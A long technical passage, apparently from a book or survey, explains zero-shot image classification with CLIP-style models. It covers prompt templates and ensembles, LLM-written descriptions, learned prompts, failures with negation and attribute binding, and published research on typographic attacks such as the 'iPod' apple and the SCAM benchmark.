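A user who can't tell which template is best can use several at once. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". Averaging them into a prompt ensemble raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the single default template. Across 36 datasets, combining better prompts with ensembling raised accuracy by almost five points over bare class names, about as much as using four times the computing power.

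The averaging takes place on the text embeddings. Write $v_{c,t}$ for the embedding of class $c$ in template $t$, and $T$ for the number of templates. The classifier's weights for the class are then

$$w_c=\frac{m_c}{\lVert m_c\rVert},\qquad m_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{c,t}$$

where dividing by the length $\lVert m_c\rVert$ brings the average back to length 1. Each class still has a single vector, so classifying a picture with 80 templates takes no longer than with one. Details that differ between the templates, such as "big" and "small", partly cancel out, and what the captions share, mainly the class, remains.

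For a picture with embedding $u$, the score works out as

$$u\cdot w_c=\frac{1}{\lVert m_c\rVert}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\cdot v_{c,t}\right)$$

which is the picture's average cosine with the class's captions, divided by the length of their mean. That length is smaller when the captions point in more varied directions, so the rescaling slightly favours classes whose captions disagree. Suppose a picture has an average cosine of 0.26 with each of two classes, and each class has two captions. If one class's captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, their mean has length 0.949 and the score becomes 0.274. If the other's have a cosine of 0.9, the length is 0.975 and the score is 0.267. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, that turns an exact tie into odds of about two to one.

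The templates are less general than they seem. *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that CLIP's list for ImageNet includes "a black and white photo of the {}." and "a toy {}." Whoever wrote these knew that ImageNet contains such pictures. Someone classifying a collection they hadn't seen would have to guess which templates to include.

Templates matter less on ImageNet with a newer model. Volkov and colleagues tested the largest SigLIP 2 model with seven standard templates and three sets of class names: WordNet's, OpenAI's, and a later revision of OpenAI's. WordNet is the lexical database that supplied ImageNet's categories. In the table, all rows except the first use the revised names.

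| Caption | SigLIP 2 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| WordNet name alone | 81.1% |
| Revised name alone | 83.4% |
| "itap of a {class name}" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| "a bad photo of the {class name}" | 84.0% |
| "art of the {class name}" | 81.4% |
| "a {class name} in a video game" | 80.0% |
| "a origami {class name}" | 79.9% |
| Average of the seven templates | 85.0% |

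Better names added 2.3 points, and averaging the templates added another 1.6. In the original CLIP, templates and averaging together added almost five points. The two template gains are not strictly comparable, since CLIP's ensemble had 80 templates, but they suggest that SigLIP 2 works better than CLIP with bare names. The average beat every individual template, even though it included the origami and video-game captions, which did worse on their own than the bare name. Volkov and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models.

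### The same words in different models

Not every recent model handles bare class names as well as SigLIP 2. In *Hyper3-CLIP*, Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-style model on about 13 million images with captions and labelled parts. They tested it on photographs of food, birds and flowers, using templates from earlier work such as "flowers : {}." and "bird pics : {}." The model averaged 3.26% accuracy over the three datasets, not far above guessing, but reached 42.11% with "a photo of a {}."

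Two earlier models of the same type gained only three to four points from the change. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that their text encoder had trained on longer phrases and so handled the terse templates badly. The templates would then be an extreme case of captions unlike those seen in training.

The choice of template also changed which model scored highest. Over a suite of 16 datasets, the new model averaged 40.6% with the older templates on those three datasets, the lowest score of the three models compared. Switching those three to the photo template, with the wording for the other 13 unchanged, raised its average to 47.8%, the highest. A table of zero-shot results therefore compares combinations of model and wording, and a low score may mean only that the wording suits another model.

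The text encoder can alter the result even when the captions stay the same. Char and colleagues used CLIP's standard templates for all their models and found that, with small training sets, zero-shot accuracy can fall as the text encoder grows. With an image encoder of ordinary size, a text encoder of 18 million parameters averaged 38.1%, compared with 37.7% for the usual 63 million. The decline was steepest on fine-grained tasks, which require telling similar categories apart. Larger text encoders spread the embeddings more evenly through the space but matched captions less closely to their own pictures.

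### Descriptions written by language models

A template has to fit every class, so it can't mention a tiger's stripes or a tree frog's eyes. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class in a photo. They turned each feature into a caption, such as "tiger, which has stripes", and scored each class by the photo's average match with that class's captions. On ImageNet, this was three to five percentage points more accurate than using bare class names, depending on the CLIP model.

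Much of that gain disappears when the method is compared with a good set of templates. Pratt and colleagues tested it on one of the larger CLIP models, where it reached 75.0% and the 80 hand-written templates reached 75.5%. Their own method, CuPL, has GPT-3 write whole sentences, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." They asked for 50 sentences per class and averaged their embeddings, which gave 76.7%. Over 15 datasets, CuPL raised the average from 73.4% to 74.8%, and the largest gain, 6.5 points, was on textures.

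Ambiguous class names also cause errors in generated descriptions, because GPT-3 is given only the name, not the images. ImageNet's "Vespa" is a scooter, but GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. Pratt and colleagues had to resolve such ambiguities by hand, asking for a description of "a pet boxer" and specifying that a "Tornado" was an aircraft. GPT-3 also included taste and smell in its description of jackfruit, which are not visible in an image.

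Descriptions are attractive because a user can read and change them. In one case, GPT-3's description of a wedding mostly had the groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick replaced this with several kinds of dress, including the kimono and the West African dashiki, and the classifier recognised far more weddings from other cultures.

### Random words as a control

Descriptions may improve accuracy because a word like "stripes" helps the classifier match images that contain stripes. Roth and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters. Their method, WaffleCLIP, adds these to the class name and averages over 30 such captions. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for a small CLIP model.

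| What follows the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.2% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.0% |

Random text did as well as real descriptions, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied captions that all contain the class name. A larger CLIP model also scored about the same with both, at 69.1% for descriptions and 69.0% for random text. Adding random noise directly to the text embeddings did not help, so the variation has to come through the text encoder.

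CLIP does use the descriptions, since random words did no harm but descriptions of the wrong class pushed accuracy below that of the plain template. These wrong descriptions lowered accuracy by almost ten points on satellite images and 3.5 on ImageNet, but did not lower it on bird species. The wrong descriptions of birds still described birds, so CLIP appears to respond to the general subject of the text while making little use of the details that distinguish one species from another, which are the main reason for writing a description.

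Another test by Roth and colleagues suggests that individual features don't carry the information. If they did, a picture's best-matching description should be a good guide to its class, but using only that description lowered accuracy over 11 datasets from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the plain template's 55.0%.

Real descriptions changed more of the model's answers than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Adding them to captions that already had random words and a common term such as "food" raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%. Roth and colleagues think the descriptions mostly add a more structured kind of variation, not extra meaning that CLIP understands.

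CLIP probably knew the categories in all of these tests by name, so descriptions could add little. Menon and Vondrick also tried two categories that became famous only after CLIP's training: the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. They mixed a few pictures of each into ImageNet's validation set. Searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures, while searching with GPT-3's descriptions found them all. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two categories and a few pictures, and Wordle's grid of coloured squares is easy to describe. Still, the names supplied almost no information here, so it must have come from the descriptions.

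### Learned prompts

If the wording is so hard to get right, a computer can search for it. CoOp, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced, removes the words around the class name and puts in 16 vectors of the kind that the text encoder uses internally to represent words. The input for class $c$ becomes

$$[V_1]\,[V_2]\cdots[V_{16}]\,[\text{name of class } c]$$

The vectors start out random. CoOp runs labelled pictures through the classifier and adjusts the vectors to reduce its errors, leaving CLIP's own parameters unchanged. In the basic version, all classes share 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, so CoOp learns 8,192 numbers.

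CoOp needed only one or two labelled images per class to beat hand-written prompts on average over 11 datasets. With 16 per class, it was about 15 points more accurate on average, and the gain exceeded 45 points on EuroSAT and 20 on textures. These gains confirm that hand-written prompts leave much of CLIP's ability unused.

The learned vectors are a prompt only in a technical sense, because they do not have to correspond to any words, and Zhou and colleagues note that there is no clear way to interpret them. The user still names the category, but the rest of the specification comes from the examples, including any accidental patterns in them. This at least partly removes the advantage words have over labelled pictures, which is that they can single out the smile and not the coloured bar beneath it.

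A phrase such as "a type of flower" should help with any flower, including species absent from the training pictures. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's learned prompt vectors do not carry over to unseen classes of the same dataset, and concluded that they had overfitted to the training classes. The paper's own method, CoCoOp, computes an additional vector from each picture and generalises much better, but it also learns from labelled examples.

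### Choosing the wording with labelled pictures

Labelled examples can also help specify the classifier when every prompt is in plain English. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual practice as trying different wordings on a held-out set of labelled pictures and keeping the best, so the labels determine which wording the classifier uses. This is a much weaker form of learning than CoOp's, because it chooses among a few sentences instead of adjusting thousands of numbers.

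Some methods described as zero-shot use examples more directly. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds each class description from ten representative pictures of that class. A generative vision-language model describes each picture, and a language model merges the ten descriptions into one. A person could read the result and check it for mistakes, but someone has to know which pictures belong to the class before the models can write it.

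Volkov and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that choosing among caption formats could achieve. They used the ImageNet validation labels to pick the best-scoring format for each class, then measured accuracy on the same images. This raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.0%. Picking the best format for each image raised it to 92.0%. Neither figure is attainable in practice, because choosing formats this way requires knowing the correct labels.

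Such a search can also reward templates that match labelling errors. For the class "polecat", the best template was "a origami {class name}", with 84% accuracy, while the next best reached 52%. ImageNet contains no origami polecats, but most pictures in that class have the wrong label, and Volkov and colleagues observed that seemingly random templates tend to do well on classes with many wrong labels. The origami template scored well because it matched the labellers' mistakes, so a lower-scoring template would have been better for finding actual polecats.

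## Negation, relations and images that match none of the listed labels

Better wording can change which caption scores highest, but some caption on the candidate list always will, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the list has only "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the picture is of a toaster. It matches both captions poorly, with cosines of 0.18 for the dog and 0.16 for the cat. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, the softmax still gives

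$$p(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{e^{18}}{e^{18}+e^{16}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

and the classifier calls the toaster a dog with 88% probability. That figure only compares the two captions with each other. It answers "which of these captions fits best?", and a user who wanted to know "is this a dog?" will misread it.

### How the candidate list decides the answer

Adding a caption changes the probabilities of all the others, even though their scores stay the same. Adding "a photo of a wolf", which scores 0.17, lowers the probability of "dog" for the toaster picture from 88% to 67%. Adding "a photo of a toaster" instead, which scores 0.26, lowers it to 0.03%. In both cases "dog" remains about 7.4 times as probable as "cat", because that ratio depends only on their two scores. Adding a caption can therefore change the predicted label to the new caption, but not from one old caption to another.

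Longer lists contain more labels that CLIP could confuse with the correct one. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP name celebrities in photographs, its accuracy was 59.2% with 100 possible names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000.

One wrong caption that nearly fits an image can lower CLIP's accuracy more than hundreds that are clearly wrong. The same researchers took 515 images from 12 surveillance-camera sequences, wrote captions by hand, and gave CLIP at least six to choose from for each image. It picked the right one for 91.8% of the images. They then added at least one caption close to the correct one, as "parking lot with red car" is to "parking lot with white car". Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close caption for 40.7% of the images.

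Those two figures leave 8.2% for all other mistakes, which is exactly the error rate of the first test. The close captions therefore account for the whole drop, and CLIP chose them almost as often as the correct ones. The original 91.8% depended heavily on wrong captions that were easy to rule out. In a further test, CLIP had to choose between two captions based on whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in the corner, and did little better than guessing.

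### Thresholds and "none of these"

One remedy is to reject any answer below a certain probability. A threshold of 90% would reject the toaster, but only by luck, since cosines of 0.20 and 0.16 would have given the top caption 98%. The right threshold also depends on the length of the list. With two captions, one always gets at least 50%. With a list of 300 occupations, Radford and colleagues tried thresholds of 4% and 0.5%, and found that the labels were worse with the lower one.

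A threshold on the cosine itself would not depend on the other captions. But CLIP's training never settles which cosine counts as a match, because adding the same amount to every score in a batch leaves the loss unchanged. The cut-off has to come from data. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, convert each cosine $s$ into a presence score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\mu)}}$$

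For CLIP, Alshehri and colleagues use $\beta=30$ and $\mu=0.22$. The toaster then scores 0.23 for "dog" and 0.14 for "cat", while a photograph with a cosine of 0.27 scores 0.82, so a user could reject both labels for the toaster. For SigLIP 2 the midpoint $\mu$ is 0.05, so a cosine threshold suited to one model can be useless for another. They estimated these values on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and found that about 50 images were enough for CLIP, although this means the method now needs some examples.

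SigLIP's sigmoid loss already contains a function of this kind, $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha\,u\cdot w+b)})$, where $b$ is a learned offset. The scores for different captions don't have to add up to 1, so a picture of a toaster can score low for both "dog" and "cat", and adding "wolf" to the list doesn't change the score for "dog". However, the offset reflects training batches in which almost every pair was a mismatch, so the user still needs to find a threshold that suits their pictures. Choosing the highest-scoring caption without a threshold still assigns every picture one of the listed labels.

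CLIP encodes each caption separately, so in the added caption "none of these", the word "these" has nothing to refer to. The caption becomes another fixed vector, and the classifier chooses it for whichever images are closest to it. "A photo with no dog and no cat" names what should be absent, but CLIP handles such phrases badly. Adding captions that name likely alternatives is more promising, though it covers only the objects the user has thought of.

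### Why a caption's vector need not record word order

A caption's vector only has to distinguish it from the other captions in its training batch, most of which describe something else. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are usually enough, since the batch is unlikely to contain "the grass is eating the horse".

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard collections, and most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before. Cutting the pictures into strips or squares and rearranging them also made little difference. A model can therefore do well on a task very similar to its training task while treating a caption as a bag of words.

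The incentive to do better is tiny, as Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, shows mathematically. "Binding" means recording which attribute belongs to which object. Lo analyses a simplified form of training in which each step compares the true caption with one wrong caption. Let $\pi$ be the share of steps in which the wrong caption is the true one with two attributes swapped, and $\pi'$ the share in which a random caption happens to contain the same words. Ignoring the pairing of attributes and objects then raises the loss by at most

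$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2$$

plus a term that becomes negligible once unrelated captions are easy to tell apart. If the two shares add up to one in 10,000, the bound is about 0.00007.

Paraphrases make the task harder still. "A red car and a blue dog" means the same as "a blue dog and a red car", so their vectors should be close. "A blue car and a red dog" contains the same words but describes a different scene. An encoder that ignores word order cannot distinguish this third phrase from the first two.

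Researchers disagree about whether a better-trained model could manage all this with one vector per sentence. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that it is impossible. In their proof, the best embedding for a picture of two objects is the rescaled sum of the embeddings for each object alone, and giving an object a colour shifts its embedding slightly towards the word for that colour. A picture of a red car and a blue dog therefore has the same embedding as a picture of a blue car and a red dog.

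Lo shows that the basic requirements can be met together as long as no scene has more objects than half the number of entries in the vector, which would be 256 objects for a 512-entry CLIP vector. Kang and colleagues require only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones, but their proof assumes the embedding that maximises a particular sum of scores, and other embeddings also meet the requirement. Lo's argument is more convincing, and it implies that the failure comes from training, not geometry. It still allows narrower limits. For one family of encodings that build up nested phrases level by level, Lo calculates that 512 entries can keep about two levels distinct.

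CLIP's text vectors also contain more information than its scores suggest. Lo measured the distance between captions and their colour-swapped versions in 18 text encoders. For a small CLIP model, the average was 0.237, compared with 1.41 for two vectors at right angles. A cosine difference of even a fifth of 0.237 would settle the classification when similarities are multiplied by 100, but the image embeddings would have to differ in the same direction as the caption embeddings. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also places the failure between the two encoders.

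### Tests with swapped words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Its relation part has 23,937 pictures, each with two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Its attribute part has 28,748 pictures, with pairs such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The model has to pick the correct caption, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes.

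NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned with hard negatives, which are wrong captions made to resemble the right one. Its training data includes a word-swapped version of each true caption, along with pictures similar to the original. NegCLIP reached 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

Much of that kind of progress came from flaws in the tests. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten earlier test tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models they compared. For example, a caption that describes grass eating a horse can be rejected without seeing the picture. For their own test, also called SugarCrepe, they had ChatGPT write fluent and sensible wrong captions, checked them by hand, and selected 7,512 examples on which the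 text-only models did no better than guessing.

On the older type of swapped captions, NegCLIP scored 94%, compared with 69% for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same photographs without hard negatives. On SugarCrepe's swaps, its lead shrank to under five points (75% to 71%), while people scored 99.5%. A later version, SugarCrepe++, gives each picture two correct captions with different wording, and a model must score both above the wrong one. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods trained on custom hard negatives lose a lot of accuracy on SugarCrepe++.

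All of these tests change the caption and keep the picture. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) changes both. It starts from 80 realistic generated scenes and includes 1,776 edited versions, each with one difference, such as a tin that is blue instead of red. On average, 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in most earlier tests that used two pictures. A model passes an item if both correct picture-caption pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time.

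None of the 22 models reached that level. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored highest, at 13.9%, and a small CLIP model scored 4.4%. Pass rates ranged from 17% to 52% when the edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 models passed less than 6% of items when it swapped the colours of two objects. The models could often detect that a colour was present but not which object had it.

The very low swap scores may have a simpler explanation than Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models systematically score the wrong pairing higher. If one caption scores slightly higher than the other on both pictures, the item fails even if the model has no tendency towards wrong pairings. Such a general gap between the captions could easily outweigh the small difference between two nearly identical pictures. Under either explanation, the scores can't be used to tell the two scenes apart.

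Generative vision-language models can do better because they process the image and text together. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a 200-item sample. However, two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 12% and 13%. None of the three is among the strongest models now available.

### Negation

Pairing the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo with no dog" does not turn a forced choice into a yes-or-no question, because the second caption also mentions a dog. Alshehri and colleagues ranked COCO photographs by how well they matched "a X" and "no X" for various objects, and the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.94). A photograph without the object matched "no X" better than one with it only 11% of the time. "Neither A nor B" also failed, as photographs containing neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair of objects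 they tried.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested this more broadly with NegBench, which has 79,000 examples, including photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In its multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four captions that describe objects as present, absent, or some of each. Guessing would score 25%. CLIP scored 39% on COCO photographs, and versions of CLIP up to seven times larger were no better.

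On another photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. The 3% score is far below chance because a false caption that mentions something in the picture tends to match better than a true one that mentions something absent. If a picture shows a dog and no cat, CLIP tends to score "this image does not include a dog" above "this image does not include a cat".

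In the X-ray test, two specialised medical models first chose between two named conditions, then, as a yes-or-no question, between "this image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with "not". Their accuracy was 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points lower on the second task.

Alshehri and colleagues found that the text vectors contain some information about negation. They split a phrase's vector into a combination of the vectors for the objects it names and a remainder. The first part dominates the score, so the score is close to the average match with the named objects whether the phrase says "and", "or" or "neither". For "no X", the remainder points in roughly the right direction but is too weak. Amplifying it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 12% to 66%. For "neither", the remainder points the wrong way, so amplifying it did not help. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in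 Vision-Language Models* (2026) also finds a direction for negation in CLIP's space and uses it to adjust queries without retraining.

### How far better training captions help

These failures may arise because CLIP was trained on the wrong captions. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of them, since people rarely list what a photograph lacks. Lo's bound supports the same explanation, because the reward for binding grows with the share of swapped captions in training.

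Alhamoud and colleagues tested the reply directly. They used a language model to add statements about absent objects to the captions of about 10 million images, after an object detector had checked that the objects were absent. Fine-tuning CLIP on these captions raised its multiple-choice score on COCO from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the original captions of the same images lowered it to 34.7%, so the improvement came from the added negations. Further training on four-way choices raised the score to 54.4%, though some of that gain may come from practice with the test format.

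Alshehri and colleagues ran the simpler "no X" test on this model and several others. In the table, "NegCLIP" is the model trained on swapped words, "CLIP-NegFull" is the one trained on negated captions and four-way choices, and "NegationCLIP" is another model trained on generated captions with negation. The last column gives the share of ordinary captions for which the model ranks the right photograph in its top five.

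| Method | "No X" ranks photos correctly | NegBench, four choices | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% | 28.7% | 69.3% |
| CLIP-NegFull | 12.7% | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| CLIP, each object scored separately | 88.7% | 60.3% | 55.2% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column, so all the fine-tuned models still treat "no X" much like "X". Training on swapped words also did not improve NegCLIP's NegBench score, which is lower than CLIP's. Better negatives improve results on captions like those in training, but the models don't seem to learn a general rule for "not".

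Results on binding support the reply somewhat better. NegCLIP's 7.0% on CompoSET is below the guessing rate but above the 4.4% of the CLIP model of the same size. DreamLIP, trained with long, detailed captions in place of web captions, reached 13.7%, nearly as much as the best SigLIP 2 model, which had far more training data. It was also the only model to pass more than 6% of the colour swaps, though its 18.6% is only about the guessing rate.

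The larger gains have come from changing how the model compares text and picture. Kang and colleagues keep a separate vector for each word fragment and each patch of the picture, calculate the cosine for every fragment-patch pair, and train a small network to read the resulting grid. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on a four-option test of spatial relations, and from 41.5% to 48.6% on NegBench's COCO questions. These gains came with weak performance on ordinary search, where Alshehri and colleagues measured 34.6% for this method. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) also aligns local parts of text and picture, but leaves CLIP itself unchanged. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, a hard test of compositional matching, it scored 15.1, compared with 1.4 for CLIP and 1.8 for NegCLIP. Training it on generated hard negatives gave 13.2, slightly less than training it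 on ordinary COCO data.

Alshehri and colleagues handle negation outside the encoder, and their result is in the last row of the table. A language model splits a query such as "umbrella and no person" into its objects, and CLIP scores each object separately. A formula then replaces the presence score $p$ with $1-p$ for each negated object. For "and", it combines the scores with a mean that stays close to the lowest one. A picture that scores 0.8 for "umbrella" and 0.9 for "person" gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.85. The final method uses the result to correct CLIP's ordinary score, so queries without words like "no" and "and" keep their old ranking. With SigLIP 2, it raised the NegBench score from 27.2% to 65.2%. Learning to score each image-text pair separately had evidently not taught SigLIP 2 negation, but the model recognised the objects well enough for the formula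 to work.

This repair depends on checking each part of the query independently, and binding is harder to split into independent parts. If "a red car and a blue dog" is split into "a red car" and "a blue dog", CLIP still compares each phrase with the whole picture. Both phrases may score well on a picture of a blue car and a red dog, because it contains a car, a dog and both colours. Alshehri and colleagues tested only "and", "or" and "not", and left attributes, relations and counting to later work.

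## How written words in the picture change the classification

CLIP compares each caption with an embedding of the whole picture. The image encoder puts any writing in the picture, such as a shop sign or a note stuck to a jar, into the same embedding as the objects around it. A written word can therefore raise the score of a caption that names something the picture doesn't show.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

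In a typographic attack, someone places a misleading written word in a scene, and the model names the word instead of the object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested trying to fool it with writing. Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) by putting the wrong labels on household objects. CLIP classified a plain Granny Smith apple correctly, but when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was attached, it classified the apple zero-shot as "iPod", with near certainty according to the Alignment Newsletter. OpenAI noted when announcing the result that the attack requires only pen and paper.

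To measure how often such attacks succeed beyond a few household objects, the researchers also ran an automated test on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They used RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. It classified 74.2% of the images correctly before any text was added. They then pasted a word onto each image at the same eight positions and counted a success if the target class became the top answer. They excluded images that the model had already put in the target class. In one example, the model gave a photo of a chihuahua 17.5% for "Chihuahua", its top answer. With "pizza" pasted on the photo eight times, the model gave 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

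| Pasted text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time, but Goh and colleagues had picked words they expected to work. They found some by looking for neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to related words, and the others by searching ImageNet's short class names for effective ones. An arbitrary word would probably succeed less often, and so might one copy of a word instead of eight.

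"Meow" and "trash" are not class names, so the text acts through its meaning and does not have to match a caption exactly. The success rates in the table come from linear probes, which use no captions, so the written word had already changed the image embedding. A better prompt template therefore could not have fully fixed the problem.

Goh and colleagues compared this with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. CLIP made many errors when classifying such words by ink colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that SigLIP 2 and six generative models also mostly followed the word when it disagreed with the ink. Results were less consistent for pictures of signs. CLIP favoured the word on a red "EXIT" sign but the colour on a green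 "STOP" sign.

### Labels that spell the right answer

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Fort tested the effect of adding correct labels to pictures in *Pixels still beat text* (2021). He used the 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CLIP classified 87.37% of them correctly from the class names alone. Fort then wrote the ten names by hand, cut them out digitally, and pasted the correct one onto each picture, which raised accuracy to exactly 100%.

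CLIP had misclassified 1,263 of those pictures without the label. Adding the written name corrected every one, outweighing whatever in the picture had favoured another class. The true class may often have been a close second, though, which would have made the answer easier to change. Fort also showed several pictures in which a wrong label changed the answer, but did not measure how often this happens. On one picture of a cat, the label "truck" only partly changed the classification.

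If a collection contains packaged goods or other objects with their names printed on them, high accuracy doesn't necessarily show that CLIP recognises the objects by sight, because the printed names can be enough to classify them correctly.

Tiny changes to the pixels can override the effect of a written name. Fort calculated changes, hard for a person to see, that moved the labelled pictures to yet another class. When Fort confined the changes to the label, they often failed, and CLIP still classified the picture by the written word.

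### The SCAM benchmark

Measuring the effect of ordinary handwriting requires a large set of real photographs. Early sets were small or repetitive. PAINT has 110 pictures, another set has 180 pictures with only eight words, and RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures with 100 objects and 100 words. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) has 1,162 photographs with 660 object labels and 206 words.

Nine people took the photographs with their own phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase, such as "taxi" beside a clock. Some of the words matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one they painted over the writing with the colour of the note, and in the other they replaced it with the same text typed in a standard font.

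For each photograph, a CLIP-style model chooses between two captions, one naming the object and one naming the written word. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged the text embeddings from a set of CLIP's standard templates, so poorly worded prompts are unlikely to explain the errors. In their clock example, the model gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. If the scale is at CLIP's maximum of 100, "taxi" leads by only 0.02 in cosine similarity, the same lead "dog" had over "cat" for the toaster.

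The researchers tested 99 CLIP-style models. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and 36 with the typed one. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
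| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Google | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's models score below the 50% expected from guessing, so the note biases them toward the written word. The ViT-L/14 model chose the handwritten word over the object in 60% of the photographs. Results are similar on the older datasets, PAINT and RTA-100, where this model scored 40.0% and 36.9%, while SigLIP scored 82.7% and 78.1%.

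Among models that scored above 90% with the writing covered, handwriting caused errors on an average of 359 photographs. Digitally added typed words caused errors on 341 of those photographs and on 154 others. Tests with digitally added text are therefore a reasonable substitute for photographs of real notes, though they somewhat exaggerate the effect for CLIP-style models.

The average fall of 26 points doesn't estimate how often writing would cause errors in ordinary use, because SCAM always puts the written word on the candidate list. A classifier without "taxi" on its list can't choose "taxi", although a written word can still favour a related class on the list, as "meow" did for "Siamese cat". The size of the writing also matters, since accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

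### The effect of training data

A model's parameter count had no clear relation to how much accuracy it lost. Training data mattered much more. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models that the OpenCLIP team had trained on different collections, all with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder. CommonPool is a public pool of image-text pairs from the web, and researchers select training sets from it in various ways.

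| Training data for ViT-B/16 | Accuracy with handwritten word |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, pairs whose text relates to ImageNet's classes | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |

All four models scored at least 98% with the writing covered. The three CommonPool models were each trained on about a billion pairs, so the 20-point gap between the first and third rows comes from how researchers selected the data. The filter in the third row was OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the models most affected by written words, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with it passed the weakness on to the new model. It probably gave high scores to pictures that contained their own captions.

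The LAION-2B model is harder to compare with the others because it saw 34 billion pairs, and more training can make a model more susceptible to written words. On DataComp, a filtered collection, a ViT-B/16 model that saw one billion pairs scored 80.1%, while one that saw 13 billion pairs from a larger version of the collection scored 68.4%.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored only 39.7%. SigLIP's better results may also come more from Google's data than from the sigmoid loss. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two pairs of multilingual models trained on the same captions, and the SigLIP versions averaged 75.8% against 69.0% for the CLIP versions. Almost all of that difference came from the larger pair, as the smaller two models were only one point apart.

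### Whether less affected models simply read less well

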